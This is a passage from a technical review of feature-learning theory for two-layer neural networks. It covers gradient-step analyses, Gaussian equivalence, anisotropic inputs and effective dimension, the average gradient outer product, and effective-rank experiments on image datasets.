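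Their Conjecture 2 states the limit precisely. Let n be of order d^κ₁ and p of order d^κ₂, and let κ be the smaller exponent. Consider all functions that become polynomials of degree at most κ in the remaining variables once P_U x is fixed. The coefficients of these polynomials can be any functions of P_U x. Write f_rest for the part of f∗ that is orthogonal to all such functions. If ridge regression with any penalty λ sets the output weights, then

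E[(f∗(x) − f(x))²] ≥ E[f_rest(x)²] − o(1).

If U contains only the zero vector, the conjectured bound is the lower bound in the degree rule. If U contains z₁, the term He₃(z₁)z₂ counts as linear, although its total degree is 4. The conjecture gives only a lower bound on the error and does not guarantee that the network reaches it.

Dandi and colleagues proved two cases. Proposition 1 corresponds to κ₂ = 0, where the number of neurons stays bounded and κ is therefore 0 however many samples there are. A separate theorem covers κ₁ = κ₂ = 1 after one gradient step. They illustrate the general picture with the target

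f∗ = z₁ + He₃(z₁)z₂ + He₂(z₁)He₂(z₃),

whose terms have variances 1, 6 and 4. One step finds only z₁. The table shows what the network should then be able to fit, if n is a large enough multiple of the stated power of d.

| Samples n | Neurons p | Part fitted after one step | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| order d | bounded | z₁ | 9% |
| order d | order d | z₁ + He₃(z₁)z₂ | 64% |
| order d² | order d² | the whole target | 100% |

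Without the gradient step, a bounded number of random features could not fit even z₁. In the other two cases, random features would fit only z₁, because the remaining terms have degree 4 and fitting them takes about d⁴ samples and neurons.

### Conditional Gaussian equivalence

The proved case with n and p of order d relies on a simpler model of the features after one step. Let v be the average of yx over the first batch, rescaled to length one. This is the direction that the step adds to every neuron. Write s = v·x, let x⊥ be the part of the input perpendicular to v, and let ζᵢ be the component that neuron i has gained along v. The neuron then computes approximately

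σ(ζᵢs + wᵢ·x⊥).

For a fixed value of s, this is an ordinary random feature of x⊥ with a shifted activation function. When n and p are of order d, Gaussian equivalence allows us to replace such a feature with a constant, a linear function of x⊥ and independent Gaussian noise. The shift depends on s, so all three coefficients do too:

μ₀(ζᵢs) + μ₁(ζᵢs) wᵢ·x⊥ + μ₂(ζᵢs) ξᵢ.

Here μ₀ is the average output of the shifted neuron, μ₁ is its average slope, and μ₂ is chosen to give the correct total variance. The theorem, called conditional Gaussian equivalence, shows that the original and simplified features give the same training and test errors in the limit. It assumes that the target has a linear part and that the fitted output weights stay bounded, with no single weight dominating. Constraining the fit can enforce the second condition.

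The prediction is therefore nonlinear in s but linear in x⊥ for each fixed s. This proves the conjecture's lower bound in this case, because no such prediction can reproduce the part of the target that is nonlinear in the remaining variables.

With the activation max(0, u), the average slope μ₁ is the probability that the neuron is active. Each neuron is mostly active when s has the same sign as its ζᵢ. The output layer can therefore approximate z₁z₂ by giving neurons with positive ζᵢ a positive slope along z₂ and those with negative ζᵢ a negative slope, even though no neuron has turned toward z₂.

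The approximation is good even if ζᵢ takes only the values 1 and −1. If v lies along z₁ and wᵢ·x⊥ has variance 1, the slope along z₂ is proportional to 2P(u < z₁) − 1, where u is a standard Gaussian. This function has a correlation of √(3/π) ≈ 0.98 with z₁, so the network can capture about 95 per cent of the variance of z₁z₂. More varied values of ζᵢ allow a closer fit.

### One step on two similar targets

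Dandi and colleagues tested the prediction on z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, with d = 256 and batches of 4d, 8d and 16d examples. They took one giant step, refitted the output layer with almost no ridge penalty, and varied the number of neurons relative to n.

The two targets make a well-controlled comparison because both have the linear part z₁ and a total variance of 2, so the first step learns z₁ equally well in both. The average of yx has a component of 1 along z₁ and a random error of length √(2d/n). Its overlap with z₁ is therefore about 0.82 at n = 4d, 0.89 at 8d and 0.94 at 16d. Random features can explain at most half the variance of either target in this range.

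For z₁ + z₁z₂, the step reduced the test error far below that of random features, because the network also fitted the product. For z₁ + z₂z₃, it brought no improvement. Once z₁ is fixed, z₂z₃ is still quadratic in the remaining variables, so the network cannot explain half of the variance.

### Extra width in place of a gradient step

A narrow network needs a second step to learn z₁ + z₁z₂ because it must turn its neurons toward z₂ before it can use that variable. A network with about d neurons needs only one step. Dandi and colleagues compare five targets in this way, using batches of order d. The second column gives the order of n and p that random features need.

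| Target | Random features | Steps, bounded p | Steps, p of order d |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | d² | 2 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂z₃ | d² | not learned | not learned |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + He₃(z₁)z₃ | d⁴ | 2 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + He₃(z₂)z₃ | d⁴ | 3 | 2 |
| z₁ + z₂z₃ + He₃(z₂)z₃ | d⁴ | not learned | not learned |

"Not learned" means that no fixed number of steps is enough. In the fourth target, a narrow network finds z₁, z₂ and z₃ one after another, but a wide network can stop after z₂ because the target is then linear in z₃.

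In all three cases where width helps, it saves exactly the last step, and it can do so only if the target is linear in the directions that step would have found. The target f₋ = √2 s + 2st meets this condition, so a wide network can fit it after one step. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + He₂(z₂) is quadratic in z₂, the direction still missing after the first step, so a wide network needs two steps to learn it, as a narrow one does.

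At d = 10,000, using d neurons in the first layer instead of 100 saves only one batch of order d but increases the number of weights from 1 million to 100 million.

The theorem covers only one step, so the entry for two steps with a wide network rests on the conjecture and on simulations. The simulations again used d = 256 and replaced He₃ with tanh minus its linear part, which is numerically more stable. For the third target, one step was enough to fit both products. For the fourth, the error was lower after two steps than after one, as predicted in the table.

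### Smaller steps and the number of spikes

The network can fit any function of s only after a giant step, which changes each neuron by an amount comparable to its own length. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyzes smaller steps when n, d and p grow in proportion and the target has one hidden direction. The step size is of order n^α₁, with α₁ between 0 and 1/2, and each neuron moves by about n^(α₁−1/2). This distance tends to zero as n grows, but the neurons move along the same line, so their combined effect can still be large.

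Consider the n × p matrix that lists every neuron's output on every example. If neuron i moves by δᵢ along v, its output changes by a series of terms proportional to δᵢs, (δᵢs)², (δᵢs)³ and so on. The term of order k adds a rank-one matrix with a singular value of about n^(1−k(1/2−α₁)), while the largest singular value of the untrained matrix is about √n. The term therefore stands out as a separate spike if

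k < 1/(1 − 2α₁).

There is one spike for α₁ below 1/4, two between 1/4 and 1/3, and three between 1/3 and 3/8, as long as the activation function contains the corresponding Hermite degrees. The number grows without limit as α₁ approaches 1/2. Moniri and colleagues proved that the leading singular vectors span the same space as the powers s, s², …, with the highest power equal to the number of spikes. A single gradient step thus gives the network polynomial features in s, up to a degree that depends on the step size.

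They also calculated how much each of the first two spikes lowers the test error after ridge regression on new data. Let bₖ be the coefficient of Heₖ in the target, and let γ be the overlap of v with the hidden direction, so that

γ² = b₁² / (b₁² + (d/n)E[y²]).

Compared with random features, the first spike lowers the error by Γ₁b₁²γ², and the second lowers it by a further Γ₂b₂²γ⁴. The factors Γ₁ and Γ₂ depend on the network, the ridge penalty and the ratios of n, d and p, but not on the target. The powers of γ arise because Heₖ of the estimated direction has correlation γ^k with Heₖ of the true one. An imperfect estimate therefore hurts the quadratic part more than the linear part. At γ = 0.7, γ² is 0.49 and γ⁴ is 0.24. If the target has no linear part, b₁ and γ are zero and the step does not change the limiting error.

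In the limit, the error depends on α₁ only through the number of spikes, so it stays constant between the thresholds and jumps at each one. A small simulation with n = 1,000, p = 500 and d = 300 compared two kinds of label, He₁ plus noise and He₁ + He₂/√2, which have the same linear part and total variance. The two errors fell together until α₁ reached 1/4, then separated as the network began to fit the quadratic part of the second label. At n = 1,000, raising α₁ from 1/4 to 1/3 increases the step size only from 5.6 to 10, so sharp jumps are unlikely.

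### The exact error after a giant step

At α₁ = 1/2, a finite number of spikes no longer describes the features. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce et al., 2024) handles this case by replacing the trained first layer with a random matrix plus one rank-one term. It sets the size of the random part, the strength of the rank-one term and that term's overlap with the hidden direction to match the trained network. For a noiseless tanh target, the overlap is 0.69 after a step with d examples, 0.84 with 2.5d and 0.95 with 10d.

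Their error formula is simplest when the first batch is so large that the overlap is 1 and all initial output weights are equal, so that every ζᵢ has the same value ζ. For a single-index target g, it becomes

E[(g(s) − A₀μ₀(ζs) − A₁sμ₁(ζs))² + B₁μ₁(ζs)² + B₂μ₂(ζs)²].

The numbers A₀, A₁, B₁ and B₂ solve a closed system of equations that depends on n/d, p/d, the ridge penalty, the activation function and the target. The squared term in brackets is the misfit along the learned direction. The B₁ term is the error from fitting a false linear function of the irrelevant inputs, and the B₂ term comes from the noise-like part of the features.

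Since B₁ and B₂ cannot be negative, the error can't fall below that of the best combination of μ₀(ζs) and sμ₁(ζs). With equal output weights, the network can therefore only combine these two functions of s, even after a giant step. This explains why the match between activation and target mattered so much in the work of Ba and colleagues. If both are erf, ζ = √3 makes μ₀(ζs) equal to erf(s), so the network can represent the target perfectly. A tanh network has no such exact match for a sine target.

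Cui and colleagues compared the formula with trained tanh networks at d = 2,000 and found close agreement. The best linear predictor leaves 7 per cent of the variance unexplained for a tanh target and 15 per cent for a sine target. Random features cannot do better than this when n is of order d, but the trained networks could. Larger first batches lowered the networks' error further.

The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved the formulas for first batches of at least d^(1+δ) examples, for any δ > 0. Their proof requires an odd activation function, a bounded target with a linear part, and initial output weights that take finitely many values. With a first batch of order d, the random part of the weights is no longer the same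 in every direction after the step. The model of Cui and colleagues is therefore only an approximation in this case, though it was accurate in their simulations.

Both papers found that varied output weights help. If the initial output weights take k different values, so does ζᵢ, and the network generally has 2k functions of s instead of two. In a simulation with 2,048 neurons, the activation max(0, u) and a tanh target, the test error was much lower with two or four values than with one. The theorem doesn't cover this simulation because max(0, u) is not odd, but the measured errors agreed with the formula.

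### The spectrum of the features

The 2024 proof by Dandi and colleagues also describes the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix after a giant step. Smaller steps leave the bulk of the spectrum in its untrained shape and add separate spikes beside it, but a giant step changes the bulk itself. In an example with the activation max(0, u) and a sine target, the bulk became wider and developed a longer tail, plausibly because some of the many spikes that appear as α₁ approaches 1/2 merge with it.

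A few eigenvalues of order d also lie far outside it. They arise because all neurons with the same output weight share the average response μ₀(ζᵢs), which varies with the input. Wang and colleagues had observed longer tails in trained networks, including after several steps and with the Adam optimiser. Such tails often accompany better test performance. The theorem explains the change for one step on Gaussian inputs.

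### What a second step adds in a wide network

Moniri and Hassani's formulas for two steps, with p of order d and step sizes of order p^α₁ and p^α₂, apply to both test targets. They hold when the activation function is a polynomial and the target is a sum of polynomials, each in one hidden variable. Both z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃ have this form after a rotation, because a product of two variables is half the difference of two squares.

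The new directions in the second step are averages of y·ŷ^k·x, where ŷ is the linear prediction from the first step. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂ and a new batch, ŷ is z₁ plus independent noise. The direction for k = 1 then has a component of E[z₁²z₂²] = 1 along z₂ and none along z₁, so the second step finds the missing direction. This requires α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1/2 and an activation function with a quadratic part.

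For z₁ + z₂z₃, every such average has zero component along z₂ and z₃. Reversing the signs of both variables leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label and z₁ can correlate with z₂ or z₃. For the same reason, using the same batch twice does not help.

Reuse does help with He₃(v∗·x), where v∗ is the hidden direction. If both steps use the same n examples, the prediction ŷ for a training example contains the term (d/n)y, because the example contributed to its own prediction. The direction for k = 2 then has a component of

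(d/n)²E[y³z] = 324(d/n)²

along v∗, using the average of y³z calculated earlier for He₃. Moniri and Hassani checked the formula with n = 6,000 and d between 600 and 12,000, averaging over 100 trials, and found good agreement.

When both steps used the same examples, the weight matrix in the larger simulation of this target (d = 14,000) had one singular value separate from the rest after the first step and two after the second. At the step sizes used, the formula allows new directions for k = 1 and k = 2, but the simulation used tanh, which has no quadratic part, so the direction for k = 1 does not appear. The leading singular vector was the uninformative average of yx from the first step, and the second aligned with v∗.

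These results concern the weights; Moniri and Hassani do not derive the test error after two steps. In a wide network, finding a new direction need not lower the error by much. For z₁ + z₁z₂, a network with about d neurons can fit most of the product after a giant first step. The second step matters more for z₁ + z₁z₂ + He₂(z₂), because the network cannot fit the quadratic term until the first layer has found z₂.

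## Inputs that are not isotropic Gaussian, and networks trained on real data

Real inputs rarely have the same variance in every direction. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites reports that covariance eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank in natural images, vision networks and the visual cortex of mice. When the labels depend on high-variance directions, even methods with fixed features need fewer samples. Gradient descent can also benefit, but it can fail if it does not account for the unequal variances.

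### The effective dimension for kernels

In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues gave the inputs a variance of S in each of the r directions of the feature subspace and a variance of 1 in the other d − r directions. They proved that the degree rule for kernels still holds if one replaces d with the effective dimension

d_eff = max(r, d/S).

Kernel ridge regression needs slightly more than d_eff^q samples to fit the part of the target up to degree q, and random features need about as many neurons.

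The reason is that each direction contributes to the similarity x·x′ in proportion to its variance. The total variance is about rS + d, so the share of one hidden direction is S/(rS + d) = 1/(r + d/S). This replaces 1/d in the kernel's eigenvalues, and r + d/S equals d_eff up to a factor of two. For d = 10,000 and r = 100, the counts are:

| Variance S | Effective dimension | Samples for a cubic fit |
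|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| 100 | 100 | 10⁶ |

At S = d/r, the kernel performs as well as one built with knowledge of the feature subspace, and increasing S further does not improve the exponent.

In simulations with d = 1,024, r = 16 and a target of degree 4, the kernel's error curves for different values of S nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff. A trained two-layer network had a much lower error, which depended less on S but still rose somewhat as S fell. Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain this rise.

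They also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each. On the original images, kernels, random features and a trained two-layer network had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the high spatial frequencies, which makes the inputs more isotropic, reduced the accuracy of kernels and random features far more than that of the trained network. Replacing the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance had a similar effect on these images, and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

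The results are consistent with the hypothesis that the labels depend on the directions in which the inputs vary most, but they do not identify a feature subspace. Ghorbani and colleagues call their model highly stylised and expect the low-dimensional structure of real images to be nonlinear.

### Gradient descent with one high-variance direction

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, compared kernel ridge regression with two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. They studied a single-index target, with input variance S = d^β along its hidden direction and n proportional to d. For a polynomial target of degree p, kernel ridge regression succeeds only if β is at least 1 − 1/p. The effective dimension gives the same condition, because d_eff^p = d^(p(1−β)) must not exceed d. The two-layer network succeeds whenever β exceeds 1 − 1/ℓ,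 where ℓ is the information exponent.

When d = 10,000 and the target has parts of degree 2 and 4, the kernel needs S = 1,000 and the network needs only slightly more than 100, ignoring constants. Principal component analysis would find the direction at a much smaller S, because the variance alone is enough to identify it.

Gradient descent does not always exploit this information. In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a ReLU neuron trained on the squared loss with its weight vector kept at length one. They proved that for ℓ > 2, the overlap can stay at order 1/√d forever, even when data are unlimited and the hidden direction is exactly the high-variance one. This happens for S up to order d^((ℓ−2)/(ℓ−1)), which is 100 for ℓ = 3 and d = 10,000.

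The squared loss contains the neuron's average squared output, which is the same for every unit weight vector when the inputs are isotropic. Here it grows as the neuron turns toward the high-variance direction, so it pushes the neuron away from that direction. If m is the overlap and the largest variance is scaled to 1, the push is of order m. The labels pull the neuron toward the high-variance direction with a strength of order (m√S)^(ℓ−1), because the extra variance raises the correlation between w·x and the hidden variable from m to about m√S. Comparing the two at m = 1/√d gives the threshold for S.

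Dividing each neuron's weighted sum by its standard deviation removes the push. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, does something similar. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that, with the sums divided this way, the following sample counts are sufficient when S = √d and the high-variance direction is the hidden one. The last column gives the counts when training also uses preconditioning with the estimated covariance matrix of the inputs.

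| Information exponent | Isotropic inputs | S = √d | S = √d, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d² | d^2.5 | d^1.5 |
| 3 | d³ | d³ | d² |
| 5 | d⁵ | d⁴ | d³ |

Higher variance raises the initial correlation with the hidden variable, which lowers the count. But it also makes the gradient uneven across directions, which multiplies the count by S² without preconditioning. For ℓ = 2, this increase outweighs the reduction. As S approaches d, the bounds approach d³ without preconditioning and d with it, for every ℓ. If the high-variance direction has a component of only d^(−α) along the hidden one, higher variance doesn't help until S exceeds d^α.

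These bounds apply to gradient descent in continuous time on a fixed training set, and they are not tight in general. Online SGD on isotropic inputs needs only about d^(ℓ−1) examples for ℓ ≥ 3.

Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, showed that ordinary SGD can adapt to the covariance without estimating it. Their algorithm leaves the length of the weights free. For ℓ ≥ 3, it needs slightly more than

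D/m₀^(2(ℓ−2))

examples. Here D is the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along the hidden direction, and m₀ is the initial correlation between the neuron's weighted sum and the hidden variable. For isotropic inputs, this gives d^(ℓ−1). If the hidden direction has variance S, D is about d/S and m₀ about √(S/d), so the count falls to (d/S)^(ℓ−1). For ℓ = 3, d = 10,000 and S = 100, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

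The ratio D plays the same role here as the effective dimension for kernels. The theorem requires the variance along the hidden direction to be comparable to the largest variance in the data. It also uses the correlation loss, which does not contain the squared output, so the contrast with the negative result may come from the loss as well as from the free weight length.

### Power-law variances

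When the inputs have many different variances, training can start faster and finish more slowly. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analysed phase retrieval with unlimited data when the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. The correlation between the neuron's weighted sum and the hidden variable reaches a constant size after a time of order log d, and it grows faster when a is larger.

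After that, low-variance directions slow training. The proven bound on the time needed to bring the correlation within δ of its maximum is of order δ^(−2a/(a−1)), up to a logarithmic factor. For a = 2, reaching a gap ten times smaller can take about 10,000 times as long. With isotropic inputs, each tenfold reduction adds only a fixed amount of time. Many individual weights can stay wrong even when predictions are good, because low-variance directions contribute little to the label.

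Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) also dropped the Gaussian assumption in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. If the statistics of the images do not change under translation, the amplitudes determine the covariance, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. The task was to distinguish Gaussian inputs from inputs with the same mean and covariance but altered phases at one frequency. To do this, a neuron has to find the two-dimensional subspace spanned by the sine and cosine waves of that frequency.

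The two classes first differ in their fourth-order statistics, so the information exponent is 4. For isotropic inputs, Ricci and colleagues proved that online SGD fails with far fewer than d³ examples and succeeds with slightly more than d³ log²d. A power-law spectrum can reduce the number of examples needed to nearly d, even though both classes have the same spectrum and it therefore doesn't directly distinguish them.

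They saw a related effect in a two-layer network that learned to distinguish 16 × 16 pixel patches of cotton and lace photographs. Early in training, the network did about as well on test images whose phases had been swapped between the classes as on unaltered ones, so it was relying on amplitudes. Its performance on the swapped images later got worse as it began to use phases. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a power-law spectrum also sped up the learning of phase information.

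### When counting polynomials fails

The degree rule relies on hypercontractivity, which prevents low-degree polynomials from concentrating on a few inputs. Sparse inputs can violate it. Suppose that each of 100 coordinates is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise equals 10 or −10, giving it variance 1. There are 4,950 products of two different coordinates, and each is non-zero on only one input in 10,000. A training set of 5,000 samples has more samples than these products have coefficients, but about 61 per cent of the products are zero on every sample, so the training set contains no information about their coefficients. Text data have this form if each coordinate records the presence of a rare word.

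The theorem of Mei and colleagues also requires the high-degree part of an input's similarity to itself to be nearly the same for most inputs. Images that differ widely in contrast could violate this condition.

### The average gradient outer product

Nobody knows W∗ for real data, so one cannot compute the overlap. A common substitute is the average gradient outer product of a function f, the d × d matrix

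M(f) = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

For a unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is the mean squared slope of f along u. For a multi-index target, the chain rule gives ∇f∗(x) = W∗ᵀ∇g∗(z), and therefore

M(f∗) = W∗ᵀ E[∇g∗(z) ∇g∗(z)ᵀ] W∗.

Every column of this matrix is a linear combination of the rows of W∗, so its range lies in the feature subspace. The range is the whole subspace if the r × r matrix in the middle has full rank. Otherwise, the target would be constant along some direction in the subspace, and fewer than r linear combinations of the inputs would express it.

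For z₁ + z₁z₂, the gradient in z is (1 + z₂, z₁), and the middle matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. For He₃(z), the slope 3He₂(z) averages to zero, but its mean square is 18. The matrix M(f∗) therefore also reveals directions that the average gradient misses, but computing it requires the gradient of the unknown target.

### Finding the subspace with kernel regression

The gradient of a fitted kernel predictor can be accurate enough to recover the feature subspace. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted kernel ridge regression, computed M for the fitted function on the training inputs, and took its r leading eigenvectors. Let q be the lowest degree such that the parts of the target up to degree q together involve all r directions. They proved that these eigenvectors recover the feature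 subspace when n = d^(q+δ), for any δ between 0 and 1.

A kernel can need many more samples to predict accurately than to reveal the hidden direction. For example, the target He₁(z₁) + He₄(z₁)/√24 has a linear part and a fourth-degree part of equal variance. With slightly more than d samples, the kernel can fit the linear part and reveal the hidden direction, but it leaves half of the variance unexplained until the number of samples n reaches about d⁴.

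The proof assumes that r is fixed, the target is a polynomial, and each input coordinate is independently 1 or −1. It also assumes that the feature subspace is not concentrated on a few coordinates, which excludes a target that depends only on x₁. Simulations with d = 100, including runs with Gaussian inputs and sparse hidden directions, suggest that the method works more widely.

The table compares this method with gradient descent on isotropic Gaussian inputs, using a new example or batch at every step. It omits logarithms and the extra factor d^δ.

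| Target | Kernel regression | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| He₁(z₁) + He₄(z₁)/√24 | d | d |
| He₂(z₁) | d² | d |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | d² | d |
| He₃(z₁) | d³ | d² |

Reusing examples lowers the last sample count for gradient descent to d. For growing r, the theorem by Dandi and colleagues shows that gradient descent needs about d^(1+ε) samples on its class of targets, always fewer than d². The kernel method needs more samples because it must first fit the low-degree part of the target in all d variables.

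A recursive feature machine uses the matrix M to improve its kernel. After each fit, it multiplies the inputs by the square root of M + ηI, where η is a small positive number, and fits again. Zhu and colleagues proved that the first step stretches the inputs along the feature subspace and leaves the other directions almost unchanged, apart from a common factor. For δ = 1/2, they choose η slightly above d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at d = 10,000. The variance along a hidden direction whose eigenvalue in M is 1 then rises about elevenfold relative to the irrelevant directions.

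This recreates the setting in which kernels have a smaller effective dimension, so the next fit should reach higher degrees with the same number of samples. Zhu and colleagues leave that step as a conjecture. In their simulations, further rounds substantially reduced the test error and the angle between the estimated and true subspaces.

### Comparing the matrix with trained weights

For a two-layer network, the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀs, where sᵢ = aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x) measures how strongly the output responds to neuron i. Therefore

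M(f) = WᵀKW, with K = E[ssᵀ].

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compares this kind of matrix with WᵀW, where W is the first-layer weight matrix of a trained network. The diagonal of WᵀW shows how much weight the layer gives to each input coordinate. On four classification tasks from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the correlation between the two matrices exceeded 0.97. In a network trained to detect glasses, the diagonal entries of WᵀW were large for the pixels where glasses appear.

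The neural feature ansatz generalises this observation by stating that, after training, WᵀW is proportional to some power of M. For a linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, the gradient is Wᵀa, so M = WᵀaaᵀW. If the layers start balanced, meaning that WWᵀ = aaᵀ, gradient descent with very small steps keeps them balanced. Then M = (WᵀW)², so the power is 1/2.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*) extended the result to linear networks with L layers, where the power is 1/L. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well but violate the ansatz. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024, *Feature learning as alignment*) traced the correlation to an alignment between the weight matrix and the neurons' influence on the output, which K describes in the two-layer case. A training rule designed to strengthen this alignment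 improved the learned features.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts from weight decay instead. When training with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights has converged, the penalty and the loss gradient cancel. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σⱼ ∇ₓℓⱼ xⱼᵀ,

where ∇ₓℓⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example j with respect to the input. This identity holds for any activation function, but it involves gradients of the loss instead of the network's output.

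A high correlation between WᵀW and M does not by itself show that a network has reduced the dimension of its problem, because both matrices are computed from the trained network and the comparison does not involve the target. For example, the function |x|² has M = 4I when the inputs are isotropic. A network that learned this function with equal weight on every direction would satisfy the ansatz perfectly but still use all d dimensions. To show a feature subspace, M would need to have a few large eigenvalues and the rest close to zero.

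### Shrinking effective rank on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) measured the dimension of the neurons' outputs during training. For each layer, they formed a matrix F with one column of outputs per training image and computed the effective rank of FFᵀ, a smoothed count of its eigenvalues above a threshold. Before counting, they multiplied FFᵀ by a factor that depends on the size of the network's weights, as their bound on the gap between training and test error requires.

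They trained two families of networks with SGD, momentum and weight decay:

- on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, the first two with 2,048 neurons and the other seven with between 64 and 4,096, for 200 epochs;
- on CIFAR-10, residual networks, a type of convolutional network, with between 20 and 110 layers, for 250 epochs.

In both families, the effective rank fell sharply after a short initial phase, and further in larger networks. It shrank to as little as 1/300 in the largest fully connected network and to zero in most layers of the largest residual network.

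An effective rank of zero means that every eigenvalue lies below the threshold, not that a layer's outputs are all zero. Li and Xu chose the threshold to minimise their error bound. The factor applied to FFᵀ also shrinks when weight decay shrinks the weights, so part of the decline may come from smaller weights rather than a change in the features. For the residual networks, they treated the layers as fully connected and estimated the larger matrices by random projection.

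The decline resembles the theory in that training concentrates the network's activity in fewer dimensions, but effective rank and r are different quantities. A trained first layer can produce outputs of rank far above r because it computes many nonlinear functions of z. A late layer can have an effective rank of one even if the network depends on every input direction, for example when the network computes |x|².

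### Sample thresholds on real data

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so its sample exponent κ is about 1.65. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, so its κ is about 1.35. If the inputs were isotropic, kernels at these sizes could learn only a linear fit, while networks could learn more. But on Fashion-MNIST, which is the same size as MNIST, kernels clearly beat a linear fit and matched the trained network. So the isotropic thresholds, with d equal to the number of pixels, do not describe these images.

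The effective-rank measurements follow training time at a fixed number of examples, so they do not test how many examples a network needs to find its features. The correlations on CelebA do not test this either. One could test it by training on subsets of different sizes, with images at several resolutions, and recording the sample size at which the leading eigenvectors of M stop changing. The theory would have to predict how that sample size grows with the effective dimension, since changing the resolution also changes the covariance of the pixels.
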